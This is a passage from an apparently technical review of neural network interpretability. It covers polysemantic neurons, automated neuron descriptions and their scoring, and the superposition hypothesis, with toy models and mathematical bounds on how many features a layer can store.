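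In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues nevertheless believed, after thousands of hours of studying neurons, that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, was understandable. They offered seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons detect curves at particular orientations. One was that a curve detector whose weights they set by hand closely mimicked the original. They granted that none of this evidence rules out that the neurons also respond to something else in rare cases.

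Whether two triggers are unrelated is also a human judgement. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two examples from the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clock faces and combination locks both have round, numbered dials, so the second neuron might have two triggers rather than three. It is harder to see what lipstick and wild boars have in common.

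### Counting patterns in language models

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, made an early count of the patterns that activate single neurons in a language model. They picked 160 of the 65,536 MLP neurons in a 16-layer model and found the 25 passages that activated each one most. Graduate students then listed every pattern that appeared in at least three of a neuron's passages. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

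The patterns that Geva and colleagues counted for each neuron could be related, so their average of 3.6 per neuron doesn't establish that neurons respond to unrelated things, though people often cite it as evidence of this. For example, one neuron responded to military passages that end in "base" or "bases", which involves both a topic and a word. Geva and colleagues presented the result as evidence that neurons respond to interpretable patterns, because a few recognizable patterns covered 65–80% of the passages. However, the students who labeled the patterns saw only the 25 passages that activated each neuron most, so they could not have seen patterns that appear only at lower activations.

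Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started from features instead of neurons. They trained classifiers called probes to tell from a layer's activations whether a feature is present, such as French text. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in the layer. A k-sparse probe can use at most k of them, and it predicts that the feature is present if

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + b > 0

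where the a's are the activations of the chosen neurons and training sets the weights w and the constant b. With k = 1, the probe is just a threshold on one neuron. If that works well, the neuron may be dedicated to the feature. If the probe needs more neurons, the network may have spread the feature across them.

Choosing the neurons is the hard part because a layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 92 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the feature. They then chose a set from these, using an exact search method when the set was small. They tested over 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

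In the early layers, they looked for 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many single neurons distinguished a compound almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many different unrelated phrases. Some of these activated a neuron more strongly than "social security" did, so no threshold on that neuron could isolate the term. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from everything else they observed, because most other phrases that activate one of the three don't activate the other two.

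Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a particular context. One responded to the word "return" only in code written in Go, although many programming languages use that word. Another responded to French. In the smallest model, setting a French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons and the smallest has about 12,000, so each neuron probably matters less in the largest model.

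Gurnee and colleagues warn against reading too much into either result. A feature can need three neurons even if none of them responds to unrelated things. For example, a model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. The researchers also can't rule out that the French neuron has a rare second trigger. It also responds to French names in English text, which could count either as an exception or as part of the model's French feature.

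### Scoring descriptions automatically

People can't inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
2. A simulator, which is also a language model, sees the description and some text but not the activations. It predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for each token.
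3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0.

OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

Responding to unrelated things does lower a neuron's score. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on five tokens about cats and five about cars, and 0 on 90 other tokens. Given the description "cats", a simulator that predicts 10 on exactly the five cat tokens scores 0.69, because it misses the other half of the neuron's triggers. But a description that is too broad can lower the score by almost the same amount. If it leads the simulator to predict 10 on 20 tokens, including all ten that activate the neuron, the score is 0.67, even though the description misses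 none of the triggers.

The average score for GPT-2 was 0.151, which is too low for a modest amount of mixing to explain. In a larger sample with the same proportions, a perfect description of one trigger would score that low only if the neuron had about 40 equally common triggers. Weak descriptions probably explain much of the low average. OpenAI found that humans wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 and that revising GPT-4's descriptions raised their scores. It also noted that a neuron could represent a single concept that people have no words for.

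Later tools produced much higher scores. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organization Transluce described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating the two poles of each neuron separately. For each pole, a specially trained model wrote 25 candidate descriptions, and a simulator selected the one with the highest score. These descriptions averaged 0.61 on a sample of 100 neurons, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each description after seeing its score.

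One of their examples shows how much a neuron's score depends on the description chosen. Five candidate descriptions of the same neuron scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The worst was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", while the best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". A researcher who had only the first description might have concluded that the neuron responds to unrelated things.

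The rise from 0.15 to 0.61 doesn't mean that neurons in Llama are four times as clean as those in GPT-2, because Choi and colleagues also used different text and a simulator trained for the task. When they scored their descriptions with an ordinary language model as the simulator, the average fell to 0.38, and the average for the human expert's descriptions fell to 0.34. The neurons and descriptions were the same, so the drop of 0.23 came entirely from the simulator. They acknowledge that a trained simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that a human reader wouldn't see.

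The choice of test passages also affects the score. Choi and colleagues selected each description using 20 passages from among those that activate the neuron most and only five random ones. Few of these passages could show that a description is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers every case but also predicts many activations that don't occur, and simulation scoring is too lenient towards such errors.

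Despite these problems, the higher scores weaken the claim that neurons mostly can't be described. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar case by comparing neurons with the learned units meant to replace them. However, Choi and colleagues found neurons with "bible" in their descriptions that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

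### What the top activations hide

Most of these methods rely on the inputs that activate a neuron most, and those inputs can make it seem to respond to fewer kinds of things than it does. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the vectors that the language model BERT produces for whole sentences. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences with the highest values on coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. In text from Wikipedia, the highest-scoring sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Each dataset alone would have supported a confident description of the coordinate, but the description would have been different for each one.

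Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in groups of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups whose sentences had the highest values on a coordinate, 82% of the groups whose sentences had the highest values along a random direction, and 14% of the groups of random sentences. Across four datasets, each coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

They attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's vectors. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along any direction are likely to be near one another and to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences farthest along a direction change with the dataset. The first effect might also explain what Szegedy and colleagues saw in their random directions.

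The coordinates in this study belong to BERT's final output, not to an MLP layer. The architecture gives no strong reason to expect meaningful axes there, so the tie between coordinates and random directions may not hold for neurons. Relying on top examples is risky for neurons too. Gurnee and colleagues describe an early-layer neuron that responds to many unrelated phrases, yet 16 of its top 20 examples in a collection of 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Those examples alone would have suggested that the neuron was a very narrow detector.

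Poorly chosen comparison text can cause a similar mistake. Using a probe, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and its maximum is 1. Yet paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations. The rest were section titles, which were too rare in the random comparison text to affect the score much. The neuron responded to a broader category than its label described, not to several unrelated things.

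### One description or several

A single description of a neuron can leave out one of its triggers or be too vague to distinguish between them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that gives each neuron five descriptions. The method collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning and uses a language model to describe each group. OpenAI had labelled one GPT-2 neuron "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM gave it descriptions as different as quantities, personal experiences and the articles before nouns.

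PRISM always makes five groups, however many triggers the neuron has. One test measured how often text written to fit a description activated the neuron more than control text did. Chance would give 50%. The best of a neuron's five descriptions reached 85% on average, but the mean over all five was 65%. Descriptions taken from other neurons averaged 52%. Many of the descriptions therefore fit only weakly, and some of the apparent variety in what a neuron responds to may come from the grouping.

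*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary. A language model breaks a rough description into separate conditions, and a clustering algorithm merges similar ones. They found between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings per neuron in the layers they tested of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts include near-duplicates. For example, two of the six final descriptions for one Llama neuron were the "#" that starts a comment in Python code and the beginning of a comment line in code. They also chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may not be typical.

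### When two meanings share a word

If a neuron responds to "bank" in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers, a standard measure counts two unrelated concepts. But the neuron may simply respond to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how much this matters with 407 ambiguous words in nine models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared MLP activations on pairs of sentences in four conditions:

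| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

In all nine models, activations were more alike when two sentences shared a word with different meanings than when they shared a meaning expressed by different words. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only the meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa divide this difference by the difference in similarity between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither. A positive result means that the word matters more than the meaning. The result was 0.45 in the largest model. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers, which suggests that activations in later layers depend less on the word itself.

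In a test set made of ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic by a standard measure shared a word. The figure applies only to that test set, so it doesn't mean that 57% of polysemantic neurons were wrongly flagged. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the measure for GPT-2, only 6.5–10.4% of the flagged neurons were no longer flagged. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 neurons most closely tied to each word. Shared words clearly inflate the measure, but they can't explain a neuron that responds to "social security" and to a long list of phrases with no words in common.

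### From activation to function

A description can be accurate about when a neuron activates without explaining what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could cause later layers to predict a capital letter, or it could help count sentences, and the simulation score would be the same. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 descriptions on both when neurons activate and what they do. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates on the first test, and intervening on the neurons gave little or no evidence that they had the causal role the descriptions implied. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) reports that evaluations increasingly combine both kinds of test.

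A neuron that responds to unrelated things may still have a single function. An MLP neuron has only one output vector, so it adds the same thing to the residual stream for any two triggers that activate it equally. If the same next word fits both contexts, the neuron may have one function. Or the addition may be useful in one context and an error in the other, which different neurons have to correct. Geva and colleagues found that in at least 68% of cases, a layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it, so one neuron's effect usually depends on what the others add.

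A neuron can also seem simpler than it is. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that always activate on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons' output vectors make most capitalized words more likely and most lowercase words less likely, as one would expect before a new sentence. But they also make a few lowercase words more likely, such as "amazon" and "wordpress", which often follow a full stop in web addresses.

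## How can a network store more features than it has neurons?

A language model has to represent far more properties of text than any of its layers has neurons, so it can't give each property its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues point out, for example, that models have information about people who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. The superposition hypothesis is that networks give features overlapping directions instead, so a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. The overlap causes interference, meaning that an active feature produces a false signal in the readouts of features whose directions overlap with its own. If most features are absent from most inputs, these false signals may be rare enough to do little harm. A layer would then act as a noisy, compressed version of a much larger layer with one neuron per feature, and neurons that respond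 to unrelated things would be a side effect of the compression.

Storing more features than neurons is mathematically possible, and small trained networks do it. It is much harder to establish how much large language models do it.

### Room for many directions

A space with m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two directions of length 1 is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. For two random directions in 1,000 dimensions, its size is typically about 0.03, because the positive and negative contributions of the coordinates nearly cancel. The chance that the dot product lies outside the range from −ε to ε is at most 2e^(−mε²/2), so one can draw about e^(mε²/4) random directions before expecting a pair to fall outside it. With ε = 0.2, every angle is within 12 degrees of a right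 angle, and there is room for about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000.

Small overlaps add up when many features are active. If 20 features are active at strength 1 and each has a dot product of 0.2 with the same inactive feature, the readout of the inactive feature is 4, which is four times what it would be if it alone were active at strength 1.

Different combinations of features can produce identical activations. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They represent red, green and blue by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so equal amounts of the three cancel out. A dark red, with one third of the maximum red and no green or blue, is therefore at the same point as a salmon pink with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, and no readout can tell them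 apart. But if every colour may contain at most two of the three components, the salmon pink is ruled out and each point stands for one colour.

### Reading the features back

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, generalizes this. Suppose there are n features, at most k of them are nonzero on any input, and a matrix W turns the vector x of their values into activations h = Wx. For a suitable W, a number of neurons proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to recover x exactly from h, because x is the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that W turns into h.

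A neuron in the next layer can't carry out such a search, because it only takes one dot product and applies a nonlinearity. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore asked how wide a layer must be if a single dot product has to recover each feature to within a fixed error. They proved that the width must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) × log(n/k), and that a width proportional to k² log n is enough. With 50 active features out of a million, the compressed sensing formula gives a width of about 500, while these two formulas give about 6,300 and 34,500. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the individual numbers are unreliable, but the dependence on k² is a real consequence of reading each feature with a single dot product. Adding a bias and an activation function to each readout doesn't help much.

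Garg and colleagues also proved that the number of features can grow exponentially with width, as long as the number active at once stays fixed. If each feature instead has a fixed probability p of being active, adding features also increases the number active at once, and Elhage and colleagues show that the compressed sensing limit on the number of features then grows only in proportion to width. Ignoring the constant factor, each dimension has room for 1/(p log(1/p)) features, which is about 7 when p is 0.05 and about 145 when p is 0.001.

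Two features' directions can overlap without causing interference, because the vector used to read a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. Suppose a layer represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" with the vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for "happy". Garg and colleagues emphasize that each reading vector only has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. But when there are more features than dimensions, no choice of reading vectors can remove all the interference.

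### A network with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network. Elhage and colleagues got around this by training small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, and otherwise it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The network has to copy the input through a layer with fewer than n dimensions:

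1. It computes m hidden activations, h = Wx. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i.
2. It multiplies h by the transpose of the same matrix, adds a bias for each feature and replaces negative results with zero: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).
3. Training adjusts W and b to lower the loss, L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². The importance Iᵢ determines how much an error on feature i counts.

For a single feature, step 2 amounts to

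x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

where j runs over the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If feature i is inactive and the interference is negative, the ReLU removes it completely. A negative bias removes small positive interference as well, although it also weakens the real signal. Without the ReLU, it is never worth representing more features than there are dimensions. A linear version of the network learned the m most important features and ignored the rest.

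In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used a network with 20 features of decreasing importance and about five hidden dimensions. When every feature was active on every input, the network behaved like the linear version and gave the most important features perpendicular directions. As they made the features sparser, it began to represent more features than it had dimensions. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, and more important features gradually began sharing too. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

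### Two features, one hidden unit

The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden unit, and it can be worked through by hand. Each feature is active with probability p and, when active, its value is uniform between 0 and 1.

Suppose the features share the unit by pointing in opposite directions, so W = (1, −1) and b = 0. The hidden activation is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the first feature is 0.7 and the second is inactive, the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. The network makes errors only when both features are active. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is too low by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6. Both outputs have this error, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

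Alternatively, the network can keep the first feature and always predict the mean of the second, p/2, by setting W = (1, 0) and b = (0, p/2). The first output is then always right, so the expected loss is the variance of the second feature, p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

| | Formula | p = 0.05 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the unit | p²/3 | 0.0008 | 0.213 |
| Keep one feature | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.0160 | 0.107 |

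Sharing lowers the loss when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.05 it reduces the loss by a factor of 19, and at p = 0.8 it doubles the loss. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 0.16, because an unimportant feature has to be rare to justify its interference with an important one.

The two loss curves cross at the threshold, where one arrangement replaces the other. The lowest available loss is continuous there, but its slope drops from 0.38 to 0.05. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They tested it by training ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. The second feature was either ignored, stored in superposition, or stored alone on the hidden unit, and the boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp.

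The calculation compares only two settings of the weights, but training can also produce weights in between. In a comment published with the work of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly. He found that some of the transitions are gradual and that another solution appears when both features are important and often active. In that solution, both weights are about 1/√2, so each output is the average of the two features. At exactly these weights, with equal importance, the expected loss is again p/3 − p²/4, so the threshold stays at 4/7.

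*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a different toy model that gives a similar answer, a quadratic model that Scherlis and colleagues analysed in 2022. In that model, sharing dimensions can help if a feature's kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is the average of the feature's fourth power divided by the square of its average square, and it is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. If a feature is active with probability p, and uniform between −1 and 1 when active, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, which is above 3 when p is below 0.6.

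### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features, sharing can take many forms. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a D of 1. Two features of length 1 in opposite directions each have a D of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the values of D can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

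The measured values clustered at a few fractions, which correspond to regular shapes:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | D | Dot products with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | several values |

A network with 30 dimensions can contain many of these shapes, each in its own perpendicular subspace, so features in different shapes don't interfere. In the trained networks, opposite pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity. In a pair, a triangle or a tetrahedron, all interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it whenever only one feature is active. In a pentagon, each feature has a positive dot product with its two neighbours, and the trained networks offset the resulting positive interference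 with a slightly negative bias.

These shapes depend on all features being alike and independent. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features in a pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it much rarer, the other four formed two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Features that never occur together tended to end up in opposite directions, where they could not interfere with each other. Features that often occur together became perpendicular if there was room. With less room they moved close together, and with even less they merged into one direction.

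The researchers thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably partly a peculiarity of their model. They were more confident that superposition itself would also occur in real networks.

### From directions to neurons

These results don't yet explain polysemantic neurons, because the hidden layer in these experiments has no privileged basis. Rotating the hidden activations leaves WᵀW, and therefore every output, unchanged. A pentagon of features can sit at any angle to the axes, and that angle determines which features each hidden unit mixes. In this respect the layer resembles a transformer's residual stream more than its MLP neurons.

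Elhage and colleagues therefore ran separate experiments with a nonlinear hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wx). They used ten features and five neurons, trained 1,000 networks for each setting and examined the one with the lowest loss. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became sparser, neurons represented more and more features each. At some levels of sparsity, the same network contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

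The weakness of this experiment is that copying an input doesn't require a nonlinear hidden layer, so the ReLU only makes the task harder. If the hidden neurons have biases, training makes all the biases positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

### Computing with shared neurons

To make the neurons perform a computation, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature. Features could now be negative, and the network had separate input and output weights: h = ReLU(W₁x) and y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b). One feature needs two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this solution.

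The researchers then gave a network 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if no neurons were shared. With dense features, each neuron again represented one feature. With sparse features, the network computed approximate absolute values for more than 20 features. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker activations would come from a mix of features. People who judge a language model neuron by the examples that activate it most can therefore wrongly conclude that it represents only one feature.

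Some neurons represented two features with unequal weights. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2a − b/2), then add half of its activation to the output for a and twice its activation to the output for b. If b is −1 and a is 0, the activation is 0.5. The output for b correctly receives 1, and the output for a receives an error of only 0.25. If a is 1 and b is 0, the activation is 2. The output for a correctly receives 1, but the output for b receives an error of 4. A second neuron responds to positive a and pushes the output for b below zero, where the final ReLU removes the error. The network thus turns harmful positive interference into negative interference that adds almost no error.

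Later proofs show that sharing can go much further. In 2024, Hänni and colleagues published a construction that computes the logical AND of every pair of on/off features, which is true when both are active. Each neuron receives input from a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it activates only if at least two of its inputs are active. Averaging the neurons that receive input from both features A and B shows whether both are active. Other features sometimes activate these neurons when A and B are not both active, but with sparse inputs and enough neurons the errors average out. In this construction, the width grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. This result isn't useful for networks of realistic size, because the eighth power of log₂ of a million is about 25 billion, as Shi and colleagues point out.

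Computing new features also takes more neurons than storing existing ones. Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that a layer can store exponentially many features if few are active at once. But if a network design of width m, with fixed depth and numerical precision, must be able to compute any given list of ANDs, the list can have at most about m²/log m entries. A network specialized for one list may need fewer neurons.

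It is less clear when training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. It had a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and they took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the network's design had added a linear mixture of the features to its target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixture.

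Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), trained a similar network without the mixture. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half of the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well. Under squared error, an error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as 10,000 of them, so dropping a feature completely is penalized very heavily.

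In the network trained on the fourth power, each feature had a sparse code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another, the strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. Using the list of neurons in each code and only three other numbers, they built a network whose loss was within 13% of the trained network's. Comparison networks without superposition had at least 26 times the trained network's loss.

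This is good evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition, but that it may not do so under an ordinary loss. But squared error produced shared neurons in the absolute-value task, so the task matters as well as the loss. Language models train on a different loss, which measures how well they predict the next token, and neither experiment shows which kind of solution this loss favours.

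### Larger toy models and exact guarantees

Most of the 2022 experiments used at most a few hundred features. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same copying network on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished them. The directions in one group had similar lengths, and those in the other had almost zero length. As the width increased, more features moved into the first group, and at a critical width the network represented all of them. Even the narrower networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

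When an average of E out of n features are active, the critical width grows in proportion to E log(n/E), the same formula as in compressed sensing. Well below this width, most of the loss comes from features the network drops, and extra width helps little. Above it, the loss comes from interference and halves each time the width doubles. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the network needed more width to represent them all. This model leaves out that real features are also correlated and differ in importance.

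Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved guarantees for the same kind of readout, with features that are either on or off. In one of their examples, 50 features are arranged in 25 dimensions so that the dot product of any two directions is 1/7 or −1/7. No arrangement of 50 directions in 25 dimensions has a smaller maximum overlap. With three active features, interference can raise the readout of an inactive feature to at most 3/7 and lower that of an active feature to at least 5/7, so a threshold between these values always identifies the active ones. With four, both limits are 4/7, so no threshold works for every input. Inputs that cause errors are rare, however, and in the researchers' illustration a threshold of 6/7 correctly identifies six active features.

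More generally, if the readout must work for every input, the number of active features can grow only about as fast as √m, but if rare failures are acceptable, it can grow about as fast as m/log n. Networks only have to do well on average, so the second limit is probably more relevant in practice, provided that trained directions are as evenly spread as the proof requires.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved how much superposition can lower the loss when the ReLU is replaced with an odd power, such as the cube. A network with m perpendicular directions can lower the loss by an amount proportional to pm, compared with a network that outputs only zeros. With overlapping directions and a cube, the reduction can be proportional to pm³ if the features are rare enough. At a width of 10, that reduction is 100 times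 larger, ignoring constants, but it requires more than 1,000 features, each active on fewer than about one input in 1,000. Few practical networks use a cube, but the result confirms that the benefit comes from combining sparse features with a nonlinear readout, since a linear network gains no more than one with perpendicular directions.

### Signs of superposition in trained networks

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the idea to early studies of embeddings, which predate the toy models. In one, from 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues found that an ambiguous word's embedding is close to a weighted sum of directions for its different meanings. For "tie", the main directions relate to clothing and to competition results.

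A language model's output also has more directions than dimensions by design. The smallest version of GPT-2 scores each possible next token by a dot product with that token's own vector. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and its residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so these vectors have to overlap. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore used this in 2025 to test the prediction that loss falls in inverse proportion to width. Across several families of open models, they found that the loss due to limited width fell as width to the power of −0.91 ± 0.04, compared with −1 in the toy model, so doubling the width removed about 47% of this loss instead of 50%. The match is close but doesn't prove that interference causes the loss. Tokens are also an unusually easy case, because we know what they are and how many there are.

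For hidden layers, researchers first have to estimate the features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, did this with a sparse autoencoder. They calculated each learned unit's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and defined the effective number of features as

F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

If four units have equal shares of the activation, the effective number of features, F, is 4. If one unit has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so a value above 1 means that the layer has more effective features than neurons.

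In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with superposition calculated from the weights. Networks trained on small algorithmic tasks scored 1 or less, perhaps because their inputs were not sparse. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the effective number of features was highest in the early MLP layers and then declined.

Bereska and colleagues also used the measure to test one of the toy model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues had found that superposition made their networks more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. If superposition is a main cause of this weakness in general, training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. This training did reduce superposition in image classifiers with difficult tasks or little capacity. In networks with simple tasks and plenty of capacity,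 it increased the number of effective features while making the networks more robust.

The accuracy of these figures depends on the sparse autoencoder used to produce them. If it splits one feature into several units, F rises even though the network represents no additional features. If it misses rare features, F is too low. Even the rare features it finds add little to F because their share of the activation is small. F is therefore better for comparing similar networks than for counting features.

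A stricter test would be whether one readout can recover more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions. Shi and colleagues measure this separately, as the number of recoverable features per dimension. Their definition of superposition requires only that the features' directions overlap and that a single readout recovers each feature accurately enough. Polysemantic neurons alone don't establish that a layer has more recoverable features than dimensions, or that the features' directions overlap, since such neurons can arise in other ways. Linear probes could also miss features that are present. For example, when two on/off features share one dimension in opposite directions, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each, however rare they are, but a ReLU readout explains 95% when each feature is active on 5% of inputs.

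A probe can also find a combination of features in a language model that the model never uses. Hänni and colleagues showed that a suitable random layer, without any training, allows a linear readout of the AND of every pair of features.

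## Can a neuron look mixed without superposition?

Superposition is only one explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things. The hypothesis is that features are directions and that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A list of what activates a neuron can't establish either part, because several other arrangements would produce the same kind of list. Researchers also described such neurons before superposition was offered as an explanation. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning to 2016, and quotes a 2017 description of a neuron that responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies.

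### Other ways to get a mixed neuron

A neuron may look mixed because the features are rotated away from the axes. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents "text in Hebrew" along (0.8, 0.6) and "Python code" along (−0.6, 0.8). Hebrew at strength 10 gives activations of (8, 6), and Python at strength 10 gives (−6, 8). The second neuron responds strongly to both, so it looks polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. The dot product of (8, 6) with the Python direction is −4.8 + 4.8 = 0. The right rotation would give each feature its own axis, which is impossible under superposition because there are more features than axes.

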